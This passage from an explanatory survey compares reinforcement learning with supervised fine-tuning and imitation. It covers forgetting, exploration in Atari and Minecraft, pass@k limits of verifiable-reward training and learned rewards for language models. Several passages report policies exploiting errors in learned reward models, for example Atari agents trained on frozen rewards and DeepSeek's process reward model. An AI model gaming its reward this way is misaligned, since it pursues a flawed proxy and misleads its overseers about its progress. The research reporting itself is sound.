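*RL's Razor* (2025) predicts forgetting from how far the model's answers on the new task have moved from its original ones, measured by KL divergence. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, in various wordings. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, the divergence is log(1/0.7), or 0.36. If the model instead learns to always use a teacher's correct wording, which it originally used only 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6. Both versions now always answer correctly, but the second has changed far more than it needed to.

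The researchers compared four training methods on science questions to find out why reinforcement learning changes the model less. Two used the model's own answers and two used answers from elsewhere. Within each pair, one learned only from correct answers and the other also learned from wrong ones. Both methods that used the model's own answers reached the same accuracy while diverging less from the starting model, so the difference came from the source of the answers rather than the use of wrong ones. The method that used only the model's own correct answers amounts to SFT on those answers.

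*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and tests how recent the answers have to be. Sampling them once from the original model was not enough to prevent forgetting. Sampling a new set before each pass over the data, or reusing answers from a reinforcement learning run, reduced it substantially. A developer may therefore be able to preserve old abilities without reinforcement learning, given a way to pick out good answers from the model's own attempts. *RL's Razor* picked them by checking correctness. A learned reward could pick them on tasks without a checkable answer, though any errors it made would enter the training data.

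The KL explanation has at least one exception. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a model that forgot less after reinforcement learning than after SFT, even though reinforcement learning had changed its outputs more. The old task depended on certain attention heads, which are components that pass information between words. The two methods did similar damage to these heads while the model had learned only a little of the new task. As it learned more, SFT reorganised them, while reinforcement learning left them mostly in place. The result comes from a narrow setting, and the researchers call for tests on other models and tasks.

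Some apparent forgetting is a bad habit learned from the demonstrations. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model learned to refute false mathematical statements from demonstrations that all contained a counterexample. Its score on a general maths test rose from 13% to 55%, but its rate of recognising true statements fell from 27% to zero. Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward then raised that rate to 66%, with no true statements in the training data. The improvement came from how the reward treated declining to give a counterexample. Demonstrations could also have taught the model to decline, but only if someone had noticed that such examples were missing.

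Models also forget during reinforcement learning. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked which problems a model could solve during training and found that it lost the ability to solve even some of the problems it was practising. In mathematics, the model kept learning to solve new problems, but it also forgot how to solve others at a growing rate, which cancelled much of the progress. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts fell.

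## How hard good behaviour is to find by trial

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy has already tried. A policy that drives a car at random will soon learn that braking prevents some collisions, but it will almost never complete the drive home, so a reward for arriving gives it almost nothing to learn from. Imitating a single recording of the drive removes most of that search.

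The number of possible action sequences grows quickly with their length. Atari games offer up to 18 actions at each step. If a game with all 18 requires ten particular actions in a row to score the first points, random play gets them right about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Until then, the agent receives no reward to learn from, even if the reward function is perfectly accurate.

### Nine Atari games

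The 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, mentioned several times above, tested how much demonstrations help with this search. Its full method worked as follows:

1. The policy learned to imitate a few games played by an expert game tester.
2. It played on its own, and an annotator compared pairs of clips, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long.
3. The researchers fitted a reward model to the comparisons, and the policy trained on the learned reward while continuing to imitate the expert.
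4. The annotator compared clips of the new play, and the cycle repeated for 50 million steps.

The budgets ranged from 1,133 to 6,800 comparisons per game. The policy trained on a reward learned mainly from simulated judgements, which were based on the game's true score. Six of the games were standard in this kind of research. The researchers added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because good play in them is very hard to find without demonstrations.

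The table shows average scores with the full budget. The runs with both preferences and demonstrations also used some automatic comparisons, explained below. The last column comes from an earlier experiment that trained a similar policy on the true reward.

| Game | Expert | Preferences only | Preferences and demonstrations | True reward and demonstrations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
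| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

In the paper's detailed results, combining preferences with demonstrations beat imitation alone in eight of the nine games, all but Private Eye, though the abstract reports seven. In six games, even the smallest number of comparisons was enough to do so.

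Without demonstrations, learning from preferences achieved nothing in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra comparisons didn't help in Hero. A comparison is informative only if one clip is better than the other. When neither clip contains any points, the annotator marks them as equal, which happened often in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. If the policy never reaches the first reward, it produces no clips from which the reward model could learn what to reward.

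The demonstrations that overcame this obstacle took little human time. The expert's recordings contain about 20 minutes of play for Montezuma's Revenge and 12 minutes for Private Eye, whereas 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours at the study's estimated rate of 750 an hour. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, improved results significantly. The demonstrations helped the policy get started but did not bring it to the expert's level. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored less than a tenth as much as the expert.

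### When demonstrations mislead the search

In Private Eye, adding preferences to the demonstrations made the policy much worse than imitation alone. Ibarz and colleagues fixed this by pairing clips of the policy's early play with random clips of the expert's and automatically labelling the expert's as better. The resulting policy scored 52,000, more than the policy trained on the true reward. One possible reason is that the true reward is zero for long stretches, while a reward that favours the expert's play gives some guidance during them. The same method worsened performance in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy of tunnelling through the wall and letting the ball bounce around behind it.

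Enduro, a racing game where points are easy to find, shows more clearly how a weak expert can hold a policy back. The policy could easily beat the expert, but imitation kept pulling it back towards the expert's play, so it did better without demonstrations. Gradually reducing the weight on imitation during training raised the Enduro score. The same change lowered the scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are hard to find and the policy needed the expert throughout training.

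The study's human annotators preferred clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This could have helped with exploration, since a person can recognise a promising move before it earns any points, but it left the policy stuck repeating behaviour that the annotators liked and that led nowhere. In Montezuma's Revenge they also marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise dying, and the policy became passive. Between 5% and 10% of their labels were mistakes, which mattered little in most games but did significant damage in this one.

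### Searching with a frozen reward

In the main experiments, the reward model kept receiving new comparisons as the policy changed. Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from their most successful runs and trained new policies on them from scratch. This did not help significantly in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier by giving useful scores from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies did much worse, and their predicted reward rose sharply while their true score fell sharply.

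This is an example of overoptimisation, and it happened in the same three games chosen for their difficult exploration. When real points are rare, a policy may find an error in the reward model before it finds the behaviour the model was meant to reward. In the main experiments, such exploits appeared in the clips sent for comparison, and the annotator could mark them as bad. The researchers saw temporary drops in performance during this kind of training, but they saw persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. Demonstrations therefore help the policy find good behaviour, and continued feedback from an annotator helps keep it from settling on behaviour that scores well only under the reward model.

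### Minecraft without a score

Atari games may make exploration look easier than it usually is. In many of them, a policy that takes the wrong actions dies or gets stuck, so even a policy rewarded only for seeing new things tends to score well. For this reason, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, chose Minecraft, an open world in which players pursue many different goals, for the BASALT contest. The contest had four tasks: find a cave, build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen a pair of animals, and build a house that matches its village. None came with a reward function. Human judges chose between pairs of videos, and a rating system turned their choices into scores.

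Teams could use any method, including hand-written scripts. The organisers retrained the leading entries with at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks. Ten hours is very little time for judging long attempts. In the 2022 contest, a search for a cave could last three minutes and building a house could take twelve. If someone watched two full-length attempts at normal speed for each comparison, ten hours would be enough for 100 comparisons of cave searches or 25 of house building.

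The 2021 contest hardly tested human preferences, because none of the top teams asked people for feedback during training. The third-placed team fitted a reward model to automatic labels but saw no improvement from optimising it. The team suspected that its good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. A model can learn that human players move more smoothly than a random policy without learning what a cave looks like. Shah and colleagues warn that the top three teams' scores were so close that a second round of judging might have ranked them differently. No team made much progress on building a house.

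In 2022, the organisers supplied over 600 hours of demonstrations and a network already trained on gameplay videos, so policies could walk around and explore from the start. They still had to search for the behaviour specific to each task. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the normalised scores below.

| Entry | Main method | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
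|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GoUp | Scripts, image classifiers and imitation | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying from similar recorded situations | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite | Improved BC | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | BC | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Demonstrations and preferences | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
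| KABasalt | Demonstrations and preferences | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | – | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

Two human players averaged 2.17 and 2.43, far above every entry.

GoUp won by scripting the hardest sequences of actions by hand. It used a policy trained by imitation to move around, and networks trained on about 26,000 labelled images to detect animals, caves and flat ground. Once it found a building site, a script put up the pillars, walls and door in a fixed order. No other team in the table scored above 0.04 for its house. Building a house takes many correct actions in a row, and with the script GoUp didn't have to learn them from demonstrations or rewards.

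UniTeam's method imitated players unusually literally. It searched the recordings for the situation most similar to the current one, copied the player's actions for up to 128 steps or until the two situations became too different, and then searched again. The third-placed team, voggite, kept BC but gave more weight to rare, important actions, such as pouring out the water bucket.

The two preference-learning entries finished slightly behind plain BC on average, but both beat it on the house task, and KAIROS also beat it on the cave task. These differences are too small to show that learning from preferences hurt performance. KABasalt spent much of its effort getting incompatible software libraries to run together, and the contest's advisers gave both teams research prizes for their ideas. The results suggest that ten hours of feedback did not visibly improve performance on tasks this long,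 even starting from a policy that could already explore.

### Small language models: copying or practising

A language model faces a similar search when it tries to solve a difficult maths problem. If it writes a correct solution only once in a million attempts, a program that checks its answers will almost never give a reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two ways of getting past this difficulty. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, mainly with checkable rewards on mathematics, code and science. It trained another model of the same size by distillation, which here meant SFT on 800,000 examples written with the help of its much larger R1 model, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one attempt.

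| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| Graduate-level science | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| Programming | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation won on every test, by the widest margin on the harder mathematics. But R1 itself learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without any demonstrations had raised the score of DeepSeek's largest base model on the same AIME exam from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek tried the same method on early models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, their answers got longer and more repetitive, and their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully. The larger model already solved some problems, so the reward had correct answers to reinforce.

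Model size alone doesn't determine whether reinforcement learning works. DeepSeek later applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version of the model. Distillation's advantage also isn't always large. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a comparison by the French company Mistral, in which a distilled 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.7 and one trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.9.

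In other experiments, reinforcement learning beat SFT even in small models. In *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained three models on about 8,500 maths problems. SFT used solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, while reinforcement learning used only the final answers, as a checkable reward. The table shows average percentage accuracy on five maths tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Llama-3.2, 3 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
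|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 14.4 | 20.7 | 26.6 |
| SFT | 27.9 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.2 | 21.8 | 42.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 32.2 | 18.9 | 45.5 |
| Both at once, simply added together | 29.4 | 20.0 | 40.1 |
| BRIDGE | 36.0 | 24.7 | 49.9 |

DeepSeek used nearly a hundred times as many examples as this study had problems, which probably explains some of the difference between their results. R1's solutions are also long, so this study's training limit of 4,000 to 6,000 tokens may have hurt SFT.

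Chen and colleagues propose BRIDGE, a method meant to use only the helpful part of each demonstration. It trains one copy of the model on demonstrations and rewards together and another on rewards alone. A small set of extra parameters then learns to adjust the training so that the first copy earns more reward than the second. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 30% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 32 attempts after BRIDGE, compared with 20% after reinforcement learning. The difference is only three problems, but it fits the Atari finding that demonstrations lead the policy to solutions it would otherwise miss.

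Demonstrations also protected the model against a faulty reward. When the researchers reversed the reward for a random 20% of answers, reinforcement learning's average score fell from 32.2% to 13.9%, while BRIDGE's fell from 36.0% to 32.9%. Random errors are a milder test than a learned reward's errors, which tend to follow a pattern that a policy can exploit.

### Does practice find new solutions?

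If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens solutions that a model already samples, its limits should show up when the original model gets many attempts too. The usual measure for this is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average chance of solving a problem is 10.5% with one attempt and 96% with 256. If training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the model becomes more reliable but can solve fewer problems, so its average rises to 45% with one attempt and falls to 50% with 256.

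Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, always with checkable rewards. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
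|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On AIME 2024, a Qwen model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before reinforcement learning and 19 after, and all 19 were among the original 23. In a sample of programming problems, another model no longer solved four that it had solved before reinforcement learning, and solved one that it hadn't.

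Lucky guesses could inflate the original model's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues removed problems that seemed easy to guess and read the solutions to the hardest ones left. The original model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge clearly. Their standard was somewhat generous, though. One of the two example solutions they print uses a sound method but reaches the right answer, 73, only because two arithmetic errors of 100 cancel out. The programming results are harder to explain by luck, because a program has to pass every test.

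The loss also doesn't always occur. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models slightly beat the original model with 256 attempts per problem on an easier maths test, and three did on the harder one. Longer training seems to do more damage. Still, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also found an overall loss, with models losing more solvable problems than they gained even as their accuracy on one attempt improved.

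In Yue and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its original version at every number of attempts. It was trained on the stronger model's solutions, including kinds of reasoning that its own sampling may never have produced.

### Why rare solutions disappear

The training algorithm helps to explain these losses. A common one, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

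$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The result $A_i$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of answer i. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its $A_i$ is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to training. This happens in 92% of groups for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time. Training on easier problems also changes the same network and can erase the rare solution before the model samples it.

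*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a remedy on 3,000 prompts. It trained normally on problems the original model solved often enough, but kept the model's behaviour close to the original on riskier ones. GRPO lost some of the problems the original model could solve only rarely, while the new method preserved them. Applying the constraint selectively appears to matter, because Yue and colleagues found that a KL penalty on every problem sharply reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped slightly.

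Preserving rare solutions doesn't produce new ones. Yue and colleagues argue that text is harder to explore than Go or Atari because there are vastly more possible sequences. A pretrained model makes the search feasible by concentrating on sensible text, but this also keeps it from trying unfamiliar approaches, since most departures from its usual output are nonsense. They suggest that longer interaction with an environment might supply new experience. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems arranged in a planned order can take a model beyond its original limits.

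Reinforcement learning can add many solutions on some tasks. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications, precise statements of what a program should do. After SFT, the model solved 85.7% of about 300 test problems at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward raised this to 96.3%. The resulting model solved 33 problems that the SFT model didn't, and failed on only one that the SFT model had solved. It also solved more problems with eight attempts than the SFT model did with 256. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so some of the new solutions may have been within the SFT model's reach but too rare to appear in 256 attempts. A solution that appears once in several thousand attempts is of little practical use until something makes it more common.

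### Rewarding partial progress

A program that checks only the final answer gives zero to both a nearly complete proof and nonsense. A learned reward could give credit for progress and lead the policy towards solutions it doesn't yet reach. DeepSeek tried this with a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether one was correct, and the policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

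DeepSeek also tried a search method inspired by AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek limited how many the search explored, which meant it could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a model to estimate how promising an unfinished answer was, and training a reliable one proved difficult. The researchers add that their failures don't rule out either approach.

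## What a learned reward adds when demonstrations are the only human input

When BC and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learn from the same demonstrations, extra human input can't explain why one does better. Learning a reward first takes more computation and adds another source of error, so IRL must offer some advantage to be worth using.

### Which hidden rewards are worth recovering

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, compared the two methods on 100 randomly generated tasks per experiment. Each task had 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions, and each action led at random to one of two to five possible next states. An expert that knew the task's true reward gave one demonstration of 50 to 500 steps. The learners were graded on that reward but never saw it.

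The paper's worst-case analysis favoured BC, because estimating a reward introduces errors. In the experiments, the result depended on the true reward. When every combination of state and action had its own random reward, BC pulled ahead of both IRL methods as the recording got longer. When at most one combination in 50 had any reward, IRL improved and BC got slightly worse. When the reward depended only on the state, IRL did better than BC.

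One likely reason is that simple rewards are easier to infer. In a task with 75 states and 7 actions, a reward with its own number for each state-action pair has 525 numbers, while a sparse reward has at most 10 and a state-only reward has 75. The kind of reward also affects how much a copying error matters. If every action brings an immediate reward, a wrong choice loses little, because similar rewards follow in the next state. If only states carry rewards, an action matters only for where it leads, and a wrong one can take the learner far from anything valuable.

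Piot and colleagues also changed the probabilities of the next states after the recording, as rain changes how a car brakes. BC kept its old policy, while IRL worked out a new one from its learned reward. With sparse or state-only rewards and a long enough recording, IRL beat the original expert's unchanged policy, which is the best that copying could achieve. When the reward had a random value for every combination of state and action, the change mattered little and BC remained the better choice.

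IRL had a large advantage in these tests because it computed its policies using the exact transition probabilities, including the changed ones. Both approaches had the same human data, but only IRL used these probabilities, which a robot would have to learn by practising.

### Adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), relies on such practice. It trains a discriminator D, a network that estimates the probability that an action in a given state came from the expert and not from the learner:

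$$\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\big].$$

The learner's reward is then a score such as log D(s,a), and the two sides take turns as in other IRL methods.

With equal amounts of data from each side, the best possible discriminator is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{p_E(s,a)}{p_E(s,a)+p_\pi(s,a)},$$

where $p_E$ and $p_\pi$ are the shares of the expert's and the learner's steps that consist of action a in state s. Suppose early braking at a junction makes up 3% of the expert's steps and 1% of the learner's. D is then 0.75 and the reward is −0.29. If late braking makes up 1% of the expert's steps and 9% of the learner's, D is 0.1 and the reward is −2.3. The learner therefore brakes earlier. Once the shares match, D is 0.5 everywhere and the reward no longer favours any action, so GAIL's final reward is of little use for training a new policy.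 BC-IRL, described earlier, aims for a reward that remains useful.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019), in *Understanding the Relation Between Maximum-Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Behaviour Cloning*, note that recent IRL methods could learn effective policies from very few demonstrations, where BC often fails. Comparing the algorithms directly gave them little insight into why, so they introduced f-MAX, a family of methods that includes AIRL, to make the training objectives comparable. They also showed that f-MAX fits within Ho and Ermon's general framework.

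BC's loss counts only the actions at recorded states. A discriminator also scores the states themselves, so D falls towards zero if the learner drifts to the edge of the road, where the expert never drove. The learner can then find out through practice which actions lead back. A few demonstrations may be enough to show where the expert spends time, even if they don't determine the right action everywhere.

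Keeping only some steps of each recording can exaggerate this advantage. A complete 1,000-step recording gives BC 1,000 examples, but keeping every 20th step leaves it with 50. The discriminator also loses examples, but the learner can still find the missing steps by practising. A developer with complete recordings should therefore expect a smaller gap than the one measured on thinned data.

### The reward inside a fine-tuned model

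Practice can teach a language model less about its environment, because the effect of adding a token is already known exactly. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studied IRL as an alternative to maximum likelihood for language models. But for text, one common version of IRL has the same solutions as maximum likelihood if the allowed policies meet a condition, as explained earlier.

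Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved a similar equivalence and used it to extract a reward for every token from an SFT model. Their proof treats the model as the best policy for some unknown reward r, with a bonus for randomness. Let Q be the score of the next token defined earlier, which takes account of every way of finishing the answer, and let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum of $e^{Q(s,a)}$ over all possible tokens. Then

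$$\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Adding this up over a whole answer cancels every V except the first, because V is zero once the answer ends:

$$\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-V(s_0).$$

V(s₀) depends only on the prompt. The model's log-probabilities therefore rank the answers to a prompt exactly as the reward does, so SFT has in effect already learned a reward.

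Optimising this reward with the full bonus for randomness would return the SFT model. Without the bonus, the policy would move towards the SFT model's most likely answer. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token tends to lower the total reward, and the policy learns to stop early.

Li and colleagues' method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, avoids this by comparing the finished SFT model with a copy saved halfway through its training:

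$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s).$$

If a token's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second half of SFT, its reward is 0.69, and if the probability fell from 0.4 to 0.2, its reward is -0.69. In effect, reinforcement learning pushes the model further in the direction SFT was already moving it. This resembles T-REX, but it compares two stages of training instead of better and worse demonstrations.

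The token scores can also locate mistakes. In an example about overtime pay, the researchers changed the correct multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and stayed about the same on most other tokens.

The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using the same 100,000 prompts with demonstrations for both SFT and reinforcement learning. On three sets of test prompts, GPT-4o preferred the new policies to the SFT models in 55% to 67% of comparisons. For SPIN, which also continues training with demonstrations alone, the range was 51% to 59%. When the researchers used the SFT model's log-probabilities without subtracting the halfway model's, the result was worse than SFT in 11 of 12 comparisons. The equivalence therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, and most of the benefit depended on subtracting the log-probabilities of a suitable model.

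### Rewarding similarity to the reference answer

Another approach keeps the demonstration as a reference and rewards the model for writing something with a similar meaning. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, had a model write eight answers to each prompt. An embedding model turned each answer and the reference into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the reward was the cosine similarity between the two lists:

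$$r=\frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\|E(y)\|\,\|E(y^*)\|}.$$

Here E is the embedding model, y is the new answer and y\* is the reference. SFT penalises a paraphrase for every unexpected word, while this reward can give it nearly the maximum score. The reward relies on what the embedding model learned from other data, rather than being fitted to the demonstrations, so RLSR had information that SFT lacked.

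They trained on 100,000 examples from each of two collections, TULU and INFINITY. The table shows length-adjusted win rates in percent on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of a fixed reference model. The small embedding model has 33 million parameters and the large one 8 billion.

| Model and data | SFT | RLSR, small embedding | RLSR, large embedding | SFT, then RLSR, large embedding |
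|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, 8 billion, TULU | 4.1 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion, TULU | 8.3 | 16.4 | 14.2 | 17.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, TULU | 14.1 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama, 8 billion, INFINITY | 14.9 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 30.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion, INFINITY | 21.0 | 26.3 | 30.4 | 31.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, INFINITY | 37.1 | 35.9 | 42.2 | 46.5 |

SFT alone beat both versions of RLSR in one row and the small-embedding version in another, but SFT followed by RLSR did best in every row.

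The Llama model also did much better with SFT on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions that a program can check. Training on TULU with SFT raised its score from 18.0% to 58.4%, while RLSR with the small embedding raised it only to 20.6%. An answer can match the reference's meaning while breaking a rule about its format, and reinforcement learning has little to strengthen when a model rarely follows such rules. After SFT had taught the model to follow them, RLSR raised the score to 62.7%. The two Qwen models started much higher, at 42% and 49%, and the gaps between the methods were smaller. SFT led by 3 and 8 points after training on TULU, while RLSR with the small embedding led by 5 and 3 points after training on INFINITY.

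Across 18 other kinds of tests, including IFEval, RLSR with the small embedding beat SFT on 9 to 16, depending on the model and data. RLSR won some of these because SFT made the model worse. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 81.5% of a set of school maths problems before training, 73.5% after SFT on TULU and 83.2% after RLSR. But the researchers used different software for the two methods and set SFT's learning rate 10 to 30 times higher, which may have caused some of the decline.

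### Learning to reason from demonstrations

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts adversarial imitation to step-by-step solutions. A discriminator trained to treat all demonstrations as good and all the model's attempts as bad may learn to recognise writing style instead of sound reasoning. The paper's method, R-AIRL, therefore also treats an attempt as good if its final answer matches the demonstration's. Attempts with a different final answer are treated as bad, as are demonstrations with deliberately inserted errors.

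The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the version that gives one score at the end of each solution. The last column shows reinforcement learning with a checkable reward.

| Questions | Model | SFT | R-AIRL | Checkable reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| School maths | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| School maths | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| School maths | Qwen3, 4 billion | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
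| Mixed subjects | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| Mixed subjects | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| Mixed subjects | Qwen3, 4 billion | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| Medicine | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| Medicine | Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine cases, but most of the scores have a margin of error of about 2 points, so only the gains in school maths are clear. People wrote the maths demonstrations, while language models wrote the others. The human solutions may have differed more from what the models usually write, which would make copying them more disruptive. The comparison also omits the models' scores before training, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from SFT lowering those scores. On two years of the much harder AIME exam, neither method got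 Qwen3 above 5%.

Scoring every token was riskier. It reduced the Qwen2.5 model's score in school maths to 38.4%, compared with 70.1% for SFT. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this instability to the discriminator's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy. Li and colleagues computed their token rewards from two fixed models, which didn't need updating as the policy changed.

In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy in school maths fell from 56% to 31% without matching the final answers. But if the demonstrations contain correct final answers that a program can compare, that program supplies a checkable reward with no extra human input. The checkable reward beat R-AIRL in all nine cases. The learned reward was still useful for choosing among 16 solutions to a problem, which gave higher accuracy than a random choice in 26 of 27 settings, usually by a few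 points.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) also tested poetry writing, a task with no correct answer to check against. The demonstrations contained an expert's answers but not the reasoning behind them. Training a reasoning model on such data by maximum likelihood is impractical because, for each answer, a developer would have to add up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to it.

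Their method, RARO, trains one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons and writes an answer. As the critic, it compares this answer with the expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns 1 point for picking correctly, the policy earns 1 point when the critic picks the policy's answer, and both get partial credit for a tie. If a tie earns the critic 0.55, it should declare one whenever its chance of picking correctly is below 55%. Without this option, the critic would have to guess once the policy became as good as the expert, and the policy's reward would be mostly noise.

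The table shows the percentage of correct answers in mathematics and the percentage of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the expert's. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24.

| Task | Qwen2.5 model | Before training | SFT | RARO | Checkable reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Countdown | 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| General maths | 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
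| General maths | 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| General maths | 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry | 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

RARO outperformed SFT on Countdown because it learned to search. Its policy proposed combinations, checked them and backtracked, while the SFT model had learned only to give answers. With a limit of 256 tokens, RARO scored 33.1%, below SFT's 40.7%. With 4,096 tokens, RARO reached 61.3%, while SFT's score stayed the same.

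Adding reasoning to the demonstrations was not enough. Cai and colleagues had the untrained model write an explanation for each expert answer, but after SFT on these explanations the model scored only 12.5% on Countdown. RARO's critic let it favour reasoning that led to good answers, but the method was fragile. Without a store of earlier answers to keep the critic from forgetting, the smallest model scored 35.4% in general maths, about the same as with SFT.

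### When the detour pays

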